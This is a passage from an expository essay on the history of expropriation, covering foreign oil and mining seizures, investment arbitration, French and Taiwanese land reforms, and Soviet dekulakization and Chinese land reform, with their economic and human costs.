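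Iran had much more trouble selling its oil. In 1951 it nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which was majority-owned by the British government. The company withdrew its staff, and Britain sent warships and threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil. A few large companies controlled most of the world's tankers and refused to carry Iranian oil, while Kuwait and Saudi Arabia pumped more to replace it. Iran's oil output fell by more than 90%.

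In August 1953 the American and British secret services helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Under a 1954 agreement, Iran formally kept the oil, but a group of foreign companies ran the industry and took half the profits. Anglo-Iranian, soon renamed British Petroleum (BP), had only 40% of this group. It received £25 million from Iran and much more from the companies that took over the other 60%.

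Force helped the United Fruit Company more. In 1953 and 1954 Guatemala's government took nearly 400,000 acres of the company's unused plantation land and offered about $1.2 million, based on the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded nearly $16 million. In 1954 the Central Intelligence Agency organized a coup, and the new government gave the land back.

### Cuba and Chile

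In June 1960 the foreign owners of three refineries in Cuba refused to process Soviet oil, and Fidel Castro's government took over the refineries. The United States responded by cutting its purchases of Cuban sugar. By the end of October Cuba had nationalized nearly all American property on the island, including sugar mills, plantations and banks. The United States imposed an embargo and in 1961 sponsored an invasion by Cuban exiles, which failed within days.

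American officials later certified almost 6,000 claims against Cuba, worth about $1.9 billion. Cuba has never paid them, although it paid some compensation to owners from Canada, France and several other countries it kept trading with. American pressure impoverished Cuba but didn't force it to settle, because the Soviet Union bought its sugar and supplied it with oil.

Chile's Congress voted unanimously in July 1971 to nationalize the big copper mines, in which the American companies Anaconda and Kennecott still had large stakes. President Salvador Allende's government calculated that the companies had made more than $700 million in excess profits since 1955 and subtracted this from the compensation it owed them, which left nothing to pay. The United States cut off credit and funded Allende's opponents. Kennecott asked European courts to seize cargoes of Chilean copper. This frightened some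 buyers, but Chile could still sell most of its copper.

The army overthrew Allende in 1973, and historians still disagree about how much American pressure contributed. The generals paid Anaconda about $250 million and Kennecott about $68 million in compensation, but kept the mines, which helped to pay for the armed forces.

Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, compares Chile's Allende with three other elected South American leaders who favoured state ownership: Perón in Argentina, Goulart in Brazil and Paz in Bolivia. Only Allende seized foreign firms in every major part of the economy. Kennedy's explanation is that Chile was the only one of the four countries where foreigners still dominated a vital natural resource, copper.

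### When oil states no longer needed the owners

During the 1970s, members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) took over most of the foreign companies' oilfields. Some acted suddenly, as Libya did when it took BP's field in 1971. Saudi Arabia bought out the four American owners of its oil company, Aramco, in stages between 1973 and 1980.

Payments were usually close to book value, which is roughly what the companies had spent on wells and pipelines, less wear. This left out most of the fields' value, especially after the oil price quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Venezuela paid about $1 billion, mostly in bonds. When Kuwait completed its takeover in 1975, Gulf Oil and BP asked for $2 billion and received $50 million.

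BP tried to sue buyers of Libyan oil, as it had with buyers of Iranian oil, but by then there were too many of them. Western governments did little, because they needed the oil and didn't want to push the producing states towards the Soviet Union. Many of these states still wanted the companies' technicians and tankers, so the former owners kept much of their trade by signing contracts to provide services and buy the oil.

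### How common were these seizures?

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted forced takeovers of foreign firms in developing countries from 1960 to 1979. He treated all takeovers in the same industry, country and year as a single "act", so Sri Lanka's seizure of 233 tea estates counts the same as the seizure of one giant mining company. Hajzler combines Kobrin's count with later ones.

| Years | Acts | Acts per year | Share in oil and mining |
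|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–69 | 136 | 13.6 | 28% |
| 1970–79 | 423 | 42.3 | 32% |
| 1980–89 | 17 | 1.7 | 18% |
| 1990–99 | 22 | 2.2 | 32% |
| 2000–06 | 27 | 3.9 | 37% |

The yearly number of expropriations peaked at 83 in 1975 and fell to 15 by 1977. Kobrin gave four reasons for the fall. Governments had already taken nearly all the foreign mines and oilfields, and memories of colonial rule were fading. Officials had also become better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, which gave them less reason to take them over. And governments needed foreign capital after the oil shocks. *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* (Minor, 1994) found that the decline continued, as Kobrin had expected.

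Kennedy doubts that governments calculated so carefully. Iran had some of the developing world's most capable regulators, yet its revolutionaries took over foreign firms on a large scale in 1979 and 1980 because they wanted to end Western influence. In Kennedy's data, which has a slightly higher total than Hajzler's, 28 of more than 300 governments carried out 374 of the 598 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1985. Most of the 28 came to power through a coup, a revolution or the end of colonial rule. Kennedy also warned that Argentina was taking a risk by privatizing its oil company, YPF, and in 2012 Argentina seized 51% of it from its Spanish owner.

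Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* that, from 1960 to 2006, governments were more likely to nationalize oil when prices were high and political institutions were weak. They add in a VoxEU summary that this holds within a single country over time, so the pattern isn't explained only by unstable countries happening to have oil. A government gains more by taking a field when prices are high, so owners tend to lose their fields in the years when they would have earned the most.

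### What American pressure obtained

In *The Empire Trap* (2013), the economic historian Noel Maurer examines more than a century of American efforts to protect property abroad. According to the summary by its publisher, Princeton University Press, sanctions or covert action won owners market value or more "in almost every case". Cuba is the obvious exception. Maurer counts Mexico among the successes, and has argued that the foreign oil companies there received more than their assets were worth.

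Market value can be a low standard for compensation. If a mine would be worth 1,000 in a safe country and investors think its owner has a 50% chance of losing it without compensation, its market value is about 500. An owner who is then paid 500 receives the full market value but only half of what the mine would be worth without the threat. Total losses are also hard to check. *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, a 1977 report by the US government's auditors, the GAO, found it virtually impossible to get complete figures on the value of what Americans had lost.

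Maurer thinks American presidents often didn't want to intervene, but companies were good at getting them to. International arbitration finally gave presidents an excuse to stay out.

### Treaties and arbitration

In an investment treaty, two governments promise to expropriate each other's investors only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with full payment. They also agree in advance to arbitration, so an investor who thinks the host state has broken the treaty can bring a claim without asking its own government for help. Many cases go to the World Bank Group's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). Each side usually picks one arbitrator, and a third presides. Contracts between a company and a state can provide for the same procedure.

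Tribunals normally award money rather than the return of the property. If the state refuses to pay an ICSID award, courts in more than 150 countries have to treat it like a final judgment of their own. But they can't seize embassies or most central bank reserves, so the investor has to find property abroad that the state uses commercially.

Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, argue that treaties have made it much harder for governments to renegotiate a contract that turns out too generous. But treaties can't explain why seizures fell sharply after 1975. Governments had signed fewer than 400 bilateral investment treaties by the end of the 1980s, and most of the growth came in the 1990s.

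### Uranium, gold and a refinery

Niger's military government nationalized the uranium company Somaïr in June 2025, taking the 63.4% owned by the French company Orano. In September an ICSID tribunal ordered Niger not to sell the uranium. Orano's chairman promised to sue anyone who tried to acquire it, according to ECO's *Gigante nuclear francesa põe Níger em tribunal para recuperar mil toneladas* (2026).

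La Nouvelle Tribune's *Uranium du Niger* (2026) reports that Niger still hadn't exported any uranium by the end of May 2026, leaving more than 1,800 tonnes, worth about $380 million, in the country. Niger's mining minister blamed the lawsuits for blocking sales. The country is also landlocked and has quarrelled with neighbours whose ports it used. In February its leader offered to return about 95 tonnes to France, but not the mine. The government gave Orano's old permit to a new state company in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company* (2026).

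Mali got better terms from the Canadian company Barrick without keeping the company's mine. In 2023 Mali adopted a mining code that raised taxes and the state's share in projects, and Barrick resisted. Mali jailed several Barrick employees and seized gold, and in June 2025 a Malian court put Barrick's mine, the country's largest, under a temporary administrator. In a settlement that November, Barrick dropped its ICSID case, and Mali freed the employees and returned control of the mine (Zawya, *Mali renews Barrick Mining's Loulo license for 10 more years*). A year later a Barrick executive promised Mali's prime minister that the company would respect the 2023 code (Mann 2026, *Barrick Chief Meets Mali Prime Minister*). This is close to Vernon's example, in which the state rewrites the terms and the company stays.

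Collecting an arbitration award can take years. Venezuela seized a gold mine from the Canadian company Crystallex in 2011 and didn't pay the $1.2 billion that arbitrators awarded, according to TRT World's *Venezuela denounces US-authorised 'forced sale' of Citgo parent company*. Crystallex tried to collect from Citgo, a Houston refiner owned by Venezuela's state oil company. Other creditors did the same, including ConocoPhillips, which had lost its Venezuelan oil projects in 2007.

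Late in 2025 a Delaware court approved the sale of Citgo's parent company for $5.9 billion, less than a third of the about $19 billion that creditors were claiming. The sale also needed approval from the US Treasury, according to BIC Magazine's *Citgo struggles with long-term direction as sale process remains frozen*. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the United States took control of the country's oil revenue, but that didn't settle the claims. In October, appeal judges seemed unlikely to overturn the sale, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*. *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (Mann, 2026) reports that at the start of December one of the creditors asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding, citing a rival offer of $12.13 billion.

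### Force, know-how, buyers or law

Control over buyers probably did the most to make seizure unprofitable. Iranians could pump oil in 1952 but couldn't sell it, and Niger has the same problem with uranium, which few countries can use. Cuba and the OPEC states found buyers and kept what they had taken. The boycott of Iran weakened Mossadegh's government, which a coup then removed, but the boycott didn't restore the old owner by itself.

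United Fruit got back its land, and BP part of its business, through force, but this worked only when no rival power backed the host country. Force was also useless against countries whose oil the owners' governments badly needed. Know-how protected owners only until the host country had trained or hired its own engineers. It may still explain why Mali returned Barrick's mine, since gold is easy to sell, but running a huge mine and paying for its expansion are much harder.

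Law has mostly helped owners get paid, often many years later. In Niger it did more, because the tribunal's order scared away buyers. Shareholders who only collect dividends from a foreign mine are in a weak position if local engineers can run it and anyone will buy the ore. They have to rely on their government or the courts, which have more often won them money than returned the mine. Malaysia avoided a dispute over compensation by buying Guthrie's plantations on the stock market, but it had the money to do so.

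## Does taking property from rentiers hurt the takers?

Foreign mining companies brought engineers and equipment, but many landlords do little except collect rent. Their tenants can keep farming without them, so a country that takes their land might lose much less than Uganda did when it expelled its Asian minority. France in the 1790s and Taiwan in the 1950s both took land from such landlords, and economists have studied how this affected harvests.

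### Church land and the French debt

By 1789 the French monarchy could no longer pay its debts. The new National Assembly promised to honour them, and in August its Declaration of the Rights of Man called property "inviolable and sacred". On 2 November the Assembly voted by 568 to 346 to put the Catholic Church's property at the nation's disposal.

Talleyrand, a bishop, made the proposal. He argued that the clergy didn't own their land in the ordinary sense but held it to pay for worship, schools, hospitals and poor relief, so the state could take the land if it paid for these services itself. The Assembly promised to do so, and to pay priests a salary.

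The Church let much of its land to tenants, but its clergy weren't necessarily careless landlords. Finley, Franck and Johnson (2020), in *The Effects of Land Redistribution*, point out that clergymen were prominent in the agricultural societies of the time. The law made it hard for them to sell land or even to clear it. In 1782, for example, the archbishop of Aix needed special permission from the courts to sell half his property.

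Selling so much land would take years and the government needed money at once, so it issued assignats, paper notes that people could later exchange for confiscated land. It soon used them as ordinary money and printed far more than the land was worth, especially after France went to war in 1792. By early 1796 an assignat was worth less than 1% of its face value.

The inflation defeated the purpose of the seizure. The state had taken land from one group of rentiers to repay another, its creditors. But Finley and her co-authors find no evidence that the central government recovered much from the sales, and in 1797 it defaulted on two thirds of its debt. It had already stopped paying the clergy's salaries in 1794.

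### Who bought the land

Local governments began auctioning church land in December 1790. Surveyors valued each property to set the opening bid, and buyers could spread their payments over several years. The state also seized the land of émigrés, people who had fled the Revolution, and began selling it in 1793.

In *Révolution et redistribution des richesses dans les campagnes*, Béaur (2008) puts the church land at just under 6% of France and all the confiscated land at just under 10%, or about 5 million hectares. The Church had owned about 40% of the land around Cambrai, but in many places only 1 to 3% came up for sale.

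Peasants bought perhaps a third of the total. At first officials sold whole farms, which suited rich townspeople, but from 1793–94 they offered smaller lots that more peasants could afford. In the Norman district of Bernay, 27 rich townspeople bought 39% of the church land and 350 peasants bought 33%. Nobles bought some too, according to Bodinier's *La noblesse et les biens nationaux dans le departement de l'Eure*. Béaur estimates that the sales raised the peasants' share of French land by only about three percentage points, from 40–45% to 43–48%.

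Early buyers paid high prices, which suggests that they expected to keep the land. Béaur describes Antoine-François Chartier, who bought the farm near Paris that his family had long rented. The purchase put him in debt for years, but another buyer might have evicted him. Inflation then let him pay off the debt in nearly worthless paper money.

Suppose a farmer like Chartier agreed to pay 10,000 livres for a farm. He paid 2,000 at once, when the notes were still worth close to their full value, and the other 8,000 after they had fallen to 5% of it. The second payment was worth only 400, so he got the farm for about 2,400, less than a quarter of the price, and the state lost the difference.

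Chartier kept farming the same fields, so the change of owner probably didn't disrupt the harvest much. Many of the townspeople who bought land were rentiers themselves and collected the rent that had gone to the Church.

### Did the sales improve French farming?

Finley and colleagues compared 194 of France's 534 districts. All received the same new property laws, but the share of land that the state had taken from the Church and sold ranged from zero to 40% and averaged 6%.

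Among districts in the same region, after allowing for soil and access to markets, farmers harvested about 9% more wheat per hectare in 1841 where the state had sold 10 percentage points more of the land. In 1852, farmers in those districts also left about four percentage points less of their farmland fallow and had more makers of drainage pipes nearby. The difference in yields disappeared by 1875. It returned weakly in the twentieth century, but only because of two unusual districts, Cambrai and Arles.

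Finley and her co-authors explain this by arguing that land had been hard to reorganize under the old system. Several people could hold rights over the same field, so anyone who wanted to drain it had to negotiate with all of them. The auctions gave buyers clearer titles, and rich buyers could put together holdings large enough to justify investment. Other districts took decades to catch up. The version published in 2021 gives the same explanation. The evidence that farms became larger is weaker, because it comes from average farm sizes across whole departments in 1862.

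The main difficulty is that the Church may have owned more land where farming was already productive. France had no national farm survey before 1841, so nobody can check yields from before the sales. Finley and colleagues try to address this by using each district's distance from the nearest bishop's seat. Nearly all of these seats dated from before 1200, and bishops had protected church land from lay owners. In a sample of 812 church properties, those near a bishop's seat were no more valuable per hectare than those further away, which suggests that the seats were not simply on better land. But this method gives an effect on yields about six times as large as the estimate without it. When they use only bishops' seats in the smallest towns and compare districts within regions, the effect is small and very uncertain.

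Even the study's main estimate is surprisingly large. If selling 10% of a district's land raised its average yield by 9%, and only that land improved, its yields must have nearly doubled. Neighbouring owners may have improved their land too, for instance through shared drainage projects. But it seems at least as likely that districts with a lot of church land were already better for farming. The study is therefore weak evidence that the seizure helped French farming much. It is better evidence that losing the Church as a landlord did no lasting damage, since those districts would have needed a very large head start to hide serious harm.

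Losing the nobles may have done more harm. *Emigration during the French Revolution* (Franck and Michalopoulos, 2017) found that places with more émigrés had lower incomes per person in the nineteenth century but higher ones from the second half of the twentieth. More than 100,000 people fled, possibly more often from places that were already in trouble. To account for this, the paper uses unusual temperatures in the summer of 1792 to predict how many people left each place.

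Franck and Michalopoulos argue that having fewer large landowners led estates to break up into smaller farms, where each worker produced less. People in these places later invested more in education, which eventually made them richer. Franck worked on both studies, and in both, the size of the farms afterwards matters more than the loss of the landlord. Large farms seem to have suited nineteenth-century agriculture, so dividing land equally among the takers may have reduced their output somewhat.

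### Why the buyers kept the land

The Revolution's enemies later had several chances to reverse the sales. In the Concordat of 1801, an agreement with Napoleon, the pope promised that neither he nor his successors would disturb the buyers of church land. In return, the state resumed paying the clergy and continued until 1905.

When the Bourbon monarchy returned in 1814, many émigrés expected to get their estates back. But the new king's constitutional Charter declared all property inviolable, including confiscated land that the state had sold. The émigrés recovered only the land that the state still held. In 1825 the government compensated them with more than 600 million francs in bonds.

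The state had sold more than a million properties to buyers who included rich townspeople, large farmers and some nobles. No government could take the land back without antagonizing people whose support it needed. The sales had given part of the majority a stake in the seizure, which protected the new owners better than the Declaration of the Rights of Man had protected the old ones.

The buyers still didn't feel entirely safe. *Terre et agriculture sous la Révolution et l'Empire* (Brassart, Jessenne and colleagues, 2015) describes how peasants feared, even after the indemnity, that the nobles would recover their land and feudal dues. Peasants wanted a national land register to strengthen their titles, but extreme royalists opposed it.

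The indemnity also helped the old owners. In the Eure, the department that includes Bernay, relatives had saved some of the émigrés' land. Bodinier concludes that the sales left the nobility there weakened but not ruined.

### Taiwan's landlords

Taiwan's government had little reason to spare its landlords. The Nationalist Party, or Kuomintang, took over the island from Japan in 1945, and its troops killed thousands of people while crushing an uprising in 1947. In 1949 the communists, who had won over peasants by promising them land, drove the party out of mainland China. Most Nationalist leaders owned little land in Taiwan, so they could offer land to peasants there without giving up much of their own. This fits Albertus's account of rulers who don't depend on landowners and whom nobody can stop.

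*Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (Kim and Wang, 2024) describes three stages of reform. In 1949 the government capped rents at 37.5% of the crop. From 1951 it sold public land, most of which had belonged to Japanese owners, to the farmers who worked it. In 1953 it made Taiwanese landlords give up rented land above a limit (about three hectares for average-quality rice fields) and sold that land to their tenants. This stage transferred about 139,000 hectares to 195,000 households.

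The government set the price at two and a half times the annual crop. According to Taiwan Today, a government news outlet, landlords received 70% of this in bonds paying 4% interest over ten years and 30% in shares of state-owned companies. The government repaid the bonds in rice or sweet potatoes, so it couldn't erase their value by printing money, as France had done.

The table shows what happened to a typical tenant whose field produced a crop worth 100 a year, if he paid for the land over ten years at 4% interest. The figures are before taxes and farming costs.

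| Period | Tenant pays each year | Tenant keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reforms (average rent in 1948) | 57 | 43 |
| After the rent cap | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| While buying the field | 31 | 69 |
| After ten years | 0 | 100 |

The tenant paid less to buy the field than he had paid to rent it. The landlord was owed 250, with 175 in bonds and 75 in shares. An investor who wanted a 10% return would have valued the bonds at only about 133 and the capped rent at 375. Even if the shares were worth their full 75, the landlord received about 208 for a rent worth 375. This was a partial expropriation, and landlords could do little to avoid it. Taiwan Today reports that they competed to sell once they saw that the government was serious, and that land prices fell sharply.

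Historians have often credited these reforms with starting Taiwan's economic boom, because rice yields rose by more than 40% between 1950 and 1961. Kim and Wang tested this by comparing about 250 townships. Townships with much more land in holdings just above the three-hectare limit than just below it had to redistribute more land in the last stage, but had otherwise been developing in much the same way as the others. Kim and Wang used this difference to measure that stage's effect.

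Kim and Wang found that the last stage had no detectable effect on rice yields. The sale of public land raised yields by about 6% in the average township, which is at most a sixth of the total increase. Much of this land had belonged to sugar companies, and farmers who no longer had to grow sugar cane could plant a second crop of rice. They think fertilizer and better rice varieties raised yields more than either stage did.

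Tenants may have had little reason to farm differently after they became owners. Most had paid a fixed amount of rice as rent, so they already kept anything extra they grew. Kim and Wang also argue that the last stage left farms too small and pushed women into factory work. They estimate that this stage shrank the typical farm from about 0.5 to 0.2 hectares in the average township. That estimate may be too high, since the reform mostly gave tenants the fields they already worked.

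Comparisons between townships don't support the view that land reform made Taiwan rich, but they also show no noticeable drop in the harvest from removing the landlords. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small drop, and comparing townships can't reveal harm that affected the whole island equally.

Japan's similar reform of the late 1940s may have helped more. *Land Ownership and Development* (Kitamura 2018) found that the reform led farmers to adopt labour-saving technology, which allowed young people to move to the cities.

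*A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025) found that land reform also increased support for the Kuomintang in Taiwan and for conservative parties in Japan. Survey evidence suggests that people who received land wanted political stability. Like the French buyers, they risked losing what they had gained if the government fell.

### What the takers saved and lost

Replacing a landlord was much easier than replacing the Asian managers of a Ugandan sugar works. The Taiwanese tenant in the example eventually saved 37.5 a year in rent and grew about as much rice as before. In France the people who worked the land saved less, because many of them got a new landlord.

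Landlords can still contribute through how they use the rent. Some organize irrigation, lend to tenants after a bad harvest, or invest in industry. Taiwan's government hoped that giving landlords company shares would turn them into industrialists, but other local elites soon acquired many of the shares.

The French Church did little to farm its land, but its income had paid for schools and poor relief, which the revolutionary governments replaced slowly and badly. In 1794 the state also seized the property of hospitals, and two years later it returned what it hadn't sold. Wheat yields in 1841 don't measure how much this harmed sick or destitute people in the 1790s. The poor probably lost more from the seizure of Church property than large farmers like Chartier did, and gained much less.

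It is harder to judge how much of the inflation to blame on the seizure. Church land made the first assignats believable, which helped the government start printing money. But the government was nearly bankrupt before it took the land, and it was at war for most of the following 23 years. Without the land, it might have printed money anyway or defaulted sooner. Taiwan, which had American aid and no war on the scale of France's, took land without setting off another such inflation, so seizing land from rentiers doesn't have to ruin a currency.

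## Why were kulaks and Chinese landlords destroyed as classes?

Taiwan's government paid its landlords part of what their land was worth and then mostly left them alone. The communist governments of the Soviet Union and mainland China paid nothing, deported or killed many of the owners, and held family background against the survivors' children. The victims were landlords and rich peasants in China and, in the Soviet Union, kulaks, peasants whom the government considered rich and exploitative.

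Most kulaks and Chinese landlords owned little compared with a French bishop or an oil company. Many were also among the better farmers in their villages, and both countries were short of food.

### The Soviet grain crisis

The Bolsheviks nationalized all land after the revolution of 1917, but around 25 million peasant households still farmed it for themselves. The government requisitioned grain during the civil war, then stopped in 1921 and let the peasants choose how much to sell. In 1927 they sold much less than the government wanted.

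Viola (2000), in *The Role of the OGPU in Dekulakization, Mass Deportations, and Special Resettlement*, mainly blames the government's prices. The state paid so little for grain that farmers did better by feeding it to their animals and selling meat or milk, or by selling it to private traders. Shops also had few manufactured goods for farmers to buy.

Higher prices would probably have brought in more grain, but the government wanted cheap grain for export and for the industrial towns, and a war scare made the shortage look like sabotage. From early 1928 officials and brigades of factory workers took grain by force. In 1929 the government told village councils to divide a grain quota among their households, and officials could fine a household five times the value of the grain it failed to deliver. This gave poorer villagers a reason to turn on richer ones, since the more grain the richer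 households delivered, the less the poorer ones had to give up.

Many better-off families sold their animals and tools to pay what they owed, or to stop looking like kulaks. According to official statistics, the kulak share of Russia's peasants fell from 3.9% in 1927 to 2.2% in 1929. Kulaks cut the area they sowed by at least 40%, and in many places they had sold 60 to 70% of their livestock by the winter of 1929–30. The government's threats had already destroyed or scattered much of the wealth it could have taken.

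### Three categories and a quota

On 27 December 1929 Stalin announced "the liquidation of the kulak as a class". A subcommittee of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had just suggested a milder policy. It estimated that 5 to 6 million people belonged to kulak families and thought it hopeless to exile them all. It proposed keeping most of them as workers without voting rights on the new collective farms, where peasants would pool their land, animals and tools. These workers could become full members after three to five years of good conduct.

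The Politburo chose a harsher plan. Its secret decree of 30 January 1930 sorted kulaks into three categories.

| Category | Punishment | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| Active "counter-revolutionaries" | Labour camp or execution, with exile for their families | 60,000 people |
| Less active opponents and the richest kulaks | Exile of the whole family to a remote region | About 150,000 families |
| Everyone else | Removal to land outside the collective farm, in the same district | None |

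Each region had its own quota. Ukraine's was 15,000 people for the first category and at least 30,000 families for the second. The decree suggested that 3 to 5% of peasant households should lose their farms. In 1929 the government had counted only 2.2% of households as kulaks in Russia and 1.4% in Ukraine, so officials could hardly meet the target without classifying more households as kulaks.

The OGPU, the secret police, at first scheduled 404 trains to deport 142,000 families. Within days it cut the number to about 60,000 families because the receiving regions weren't ready. The deportations were also meant to colonize inhospitable parts of the Russian North, the Urals, Siberia and Kazakhstan, according to the Dmitriev Affair's *“Special” Settlements, 1930-1933* (2020).

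Between 1930 and 1933 the Soviet government deported 2.1 to 2.3 million people. The police shot another 20,000 to 30,000 after hearings outside the courts. Werth's *Famine, 1931-1933* reports that 151,000 people died in the settlements for deportees in 1933, after officials had cut rations. This was about 14% of the people registered there at the start of the year. One estimate puts all deaths from dekulakization at 530,000 to 600,000, including later deaths in exile but not the famine in the rest of the country. Much higher totals usually include that famine.

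### Who counted as a kulak?

A household could count as kulak if it hired a worker, owned a mill, rented out machinery or traded. Even a family that had hired help for one harvest several years earlier could qualify. Poor peasants and members of collective farms helped draw up the lists of kulaks at village meetings, which let people settle old quarrels or get rid of a creditor. If a poor peasant objected, activists could call him a "kulak henchman" and punish him too.

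Officials had more to fear from finding too few kulaks than too many. A slogan in the Urals was "better to overcount kulaks than to undercount them." Between January and October 1930, the OGPU arrested 283,717 people in the first category, almost five times the quota. It classed only 44% of them as kulaks in its own records.

Police in the North Caucasus arrested 5,272 people in one batch, including 714 former traders, 315 clergy and 118 former tsarist policemen. Genrikh Iagoda, the OGPU's deputy director, wrote angrily on the report, asking why they were arresting priests. But that month the OGPU had ordered the police to arrest active members of church councils.

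Viola describes how local officials also used the kulak label to frighten other peasants into collective farms, since a family that refused to join might be dekulakized next. The share of households in collective farms rose from 18% at the start of January 1930 to more than half in March. Then Stalin publicly blamed local officials for going too far, and by the summer the share had fallen to about a quarter. Most of those who joined that winter evidently did so out of fear. The government renewed the pressure later that year, and this time most peasants stayed in.

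### Livestock, grain and famine

Peasants who expected to lose their animals to the collective farm often killed and ate them or sold them first. Other animals died later from hunger and neglect. The Soviet Union had about 70 million cattle in 1928 and fewer than 40 million in 1933. It also lost half its horses, which pulled most of the ploughs, and had too few tractors to replace them.

Meanwhile the state collected far more grain. The figures below are official ones, in millions of tonnes.

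| Year | Harvest | Collected by the state | State's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| 1930 | 84 | 22 | 26% |
| 1931 | 70 | 23 | 33% |
| 1932 | 70 | 19 | 27% |

Peasants had 62 million tonnes of grain left in 1928 but only 47 million in 1931. Historians think the real harvest of 1932 was much smaller than the official figure, so peasants probably had even less that year.

*Les grandes famines soviétiques* (Werth, 2020) estimates that nearly 7 million people died in the Soviet famines between the summer of 1931 and the summer of 1933. Other estimates start at about 5.5 million. Ukraine lost 3 to 5 million people, and Kazakhstan lost a larger share of its population.

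It is hard to say how much of this came from removing the kulaks. The deportations began before spring sowing in 1930, but that year's harvest was good, mainly because of the weather, so losing the kulaks did not cause an immediate collapse. The loss of draught animals did more lasting damage, and people who had watched the state take most of a collective farm's grain had little reason to work hard on its fields. The direct cause of the famine was probably the amount of grain the state took after harvests had fallen, and officials could have taken less.

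### How China's Communists divided the villages

China's Communist Party began taking landlords' land again in 1946, during its civil war with the Nationalists, and had finished in most of the country by 1953. It sent a work team of party activists to each village, and the team and local committees assigned every household to a class. Landlords were supposedly rentiers, who lived off rent or hired labour and did no farming themselves. Rich peasants farmed but also hired workers or rented out land. Middle peasants lived by their own work, poor peasants also had to work for others, and labourers owned no land.

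The labels fit many families poorly. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) notes that Chinese landlords often worked their own fields and were closer to well-off farmers than to owners of large plantations. In the counties studied, landlords owned about 6 acres per person, roughly six times as much as poor peasants. Official national figures imply a ratio closer to thirty. Sons inherited their fathers' labels regardless of what they did themselves, and the system lasted into the 1980s.

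Work teams encouraged poor villagers to "speak bitterness", or describe at public meetings how landlords had wronged them. Crowds at these meetings humiliated and beat the accused, and sometimes killed them. In early 1948, after a surge of killings, party leaders called for restraint and declared that "the fewer people we attack, the better." A 1950 law let landlords keep their businesses and a plot of land. But after China entered the Korean War, the leaders worried that landlords would help its enemies, and the killing increased again.

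Estimates of deaths in China's land reform run from 200,000 to 5 million. The historian Benedict Stavis put them at 200,000 to 800,000, while several later historians give 1 to 2 million. Many estimates also include people executed in a separate campaign against "counter-revolutionaries" in the same years, so they can't be compared directly. China had about 4 million landlord households in 1950. If all the victims had come from them, 200,000 deaths would mean one for every 20 households, and 2 million would mean one for every two.

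The redistribution was enormous, as official statistics show.

| Class | Share of rural population, 1950 | Share of land before reform | Share of land in 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords | 5% | 38% | 2% |
| Rich peasants | 5% | 14% | 6% |
| Middle peasants | 33% | 31% | 44% |
| Poor peasants and labourers | 52% | 14% | 47% |

About 43% of the farmland changed hands. The poorest class more than tripled its share, though its members still had slightly less land per person than average.

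### The new owners lose their land

The peasants who received this land owned it for only a few years. From 1953 the party pressed them to join cooperatives. Alesina and colleagues date the end of private landownership to the 1954 constitution, but that constitution promised to protect peasants' ownership of their land. By the end of 1956 nearly nine in ten peasant households belonged to cooperatives that owned the land collectively and paid them no rent for it. In 1958 the government merged the cooperatives into huge communes, and a famine killed tens of millions of people over the next few years.

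Weingast's model explains why a group might regret standing aside while a ruler robs its neighbours. Middle peasants seemed safe because the party repeatedly ordered its activists to leave their land alone. This probably made those peasants less willing to defend the landlords. By the time the government wanted the middle peasants' land too, it had broken the old village elite and had an organization in almost every village.

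Similarly, Russian peasants had seized the nobles' estates in 1917 with the Bolsheviks' approval, and twelve years later the Bolsheviks took control of that land and the peasants' animals.

### Did the governments want the wealth?

The kulaks' property was worth little. Officials confiscated goods worth an average of 170 to 400 roubles per household, roughly two to five months' wages for a factory worker. Siberia's government asked for 41 to 60 million roubles to take in 75,000 deported families, or about 550 to 800 roubles per family. Proper resettlement would therefore have cost more than the state was taking from a typical family. Moscow refused to pay, and the settlers got much less than they needed to survive.

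The state also gained the use of the kulaks' fields and the forced labour of the exiles. But kulak farms had produced only about 10% of output in the grain regions in 1927 and 6% in 1929. Even if the state had taken everything they grew, it would have had to get most of its grain from other peasants.

Wealth explains more in China, where landlords and rich peasants held about half the land and the party badly needed something to give its supporters, but it doesn't explain the violence. When officials in eastern China put only the worst landlords on trial and explained the new law to the rest, the rest did not resist. Taiwan's government took land from its landlords without public beatings. The Chinese government also kept penalizing landlords' descendants long after they had lost their land.

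### Control over grain and villages

Soviet policy makes more sense as a way to control the other 95% of peasants. In 1928, grain collectors dealt with 25 million separate households, each able to hide grain, feed it to a pig or sow less the following year. A collective farm's harvest was much easier to find and take. In the three years after 1928, the state doubled its collections even though the harvest fell.

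How officials chose their victims also fits this explanation. The decree gave the worst punishment to people suspected of resistance, and the police also arrested priests and former officers who had little property. Iagoda warned that there would be an insurrection without decisive action before the spring sowing. Wealth still mattered, because neighbours often respected a prosperous farmer or owed him money, so he could lead them.

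China's leaders faced a similar problem. Landowning families had dominated many villages through their wealth and connections with officials, especially after the central government weakened. Land reform replaced these families with village leaders who owed their positions to the party. When the government made itself the only legal buyer of grain in late 1953, it could rely on these new leaders to collect the grain.

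But control doesn't require killing or exiling whole families. The Politburo subcommittee had proposed collectivizing the land and keeping most of the kulaks as workers. The rejection of this plan suggests that Stalin and his allies feared the kulaks' influence even inside the collective farms, or believed their own theory that a kulak would always be an enemy of socialism.

### Making villagers take part

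Mao wanted peasants, rather than the police, to punish the landlords. He thought that people who had helped to kill a landlord would have a stake in the revolution that spectators did not. They had reason to fear the old owners' return. During the civil war, armed groups of landlords came back with Nationalist troops and murdered villagers. Millions of peasants who had gained land joined or supplied the Communist army.

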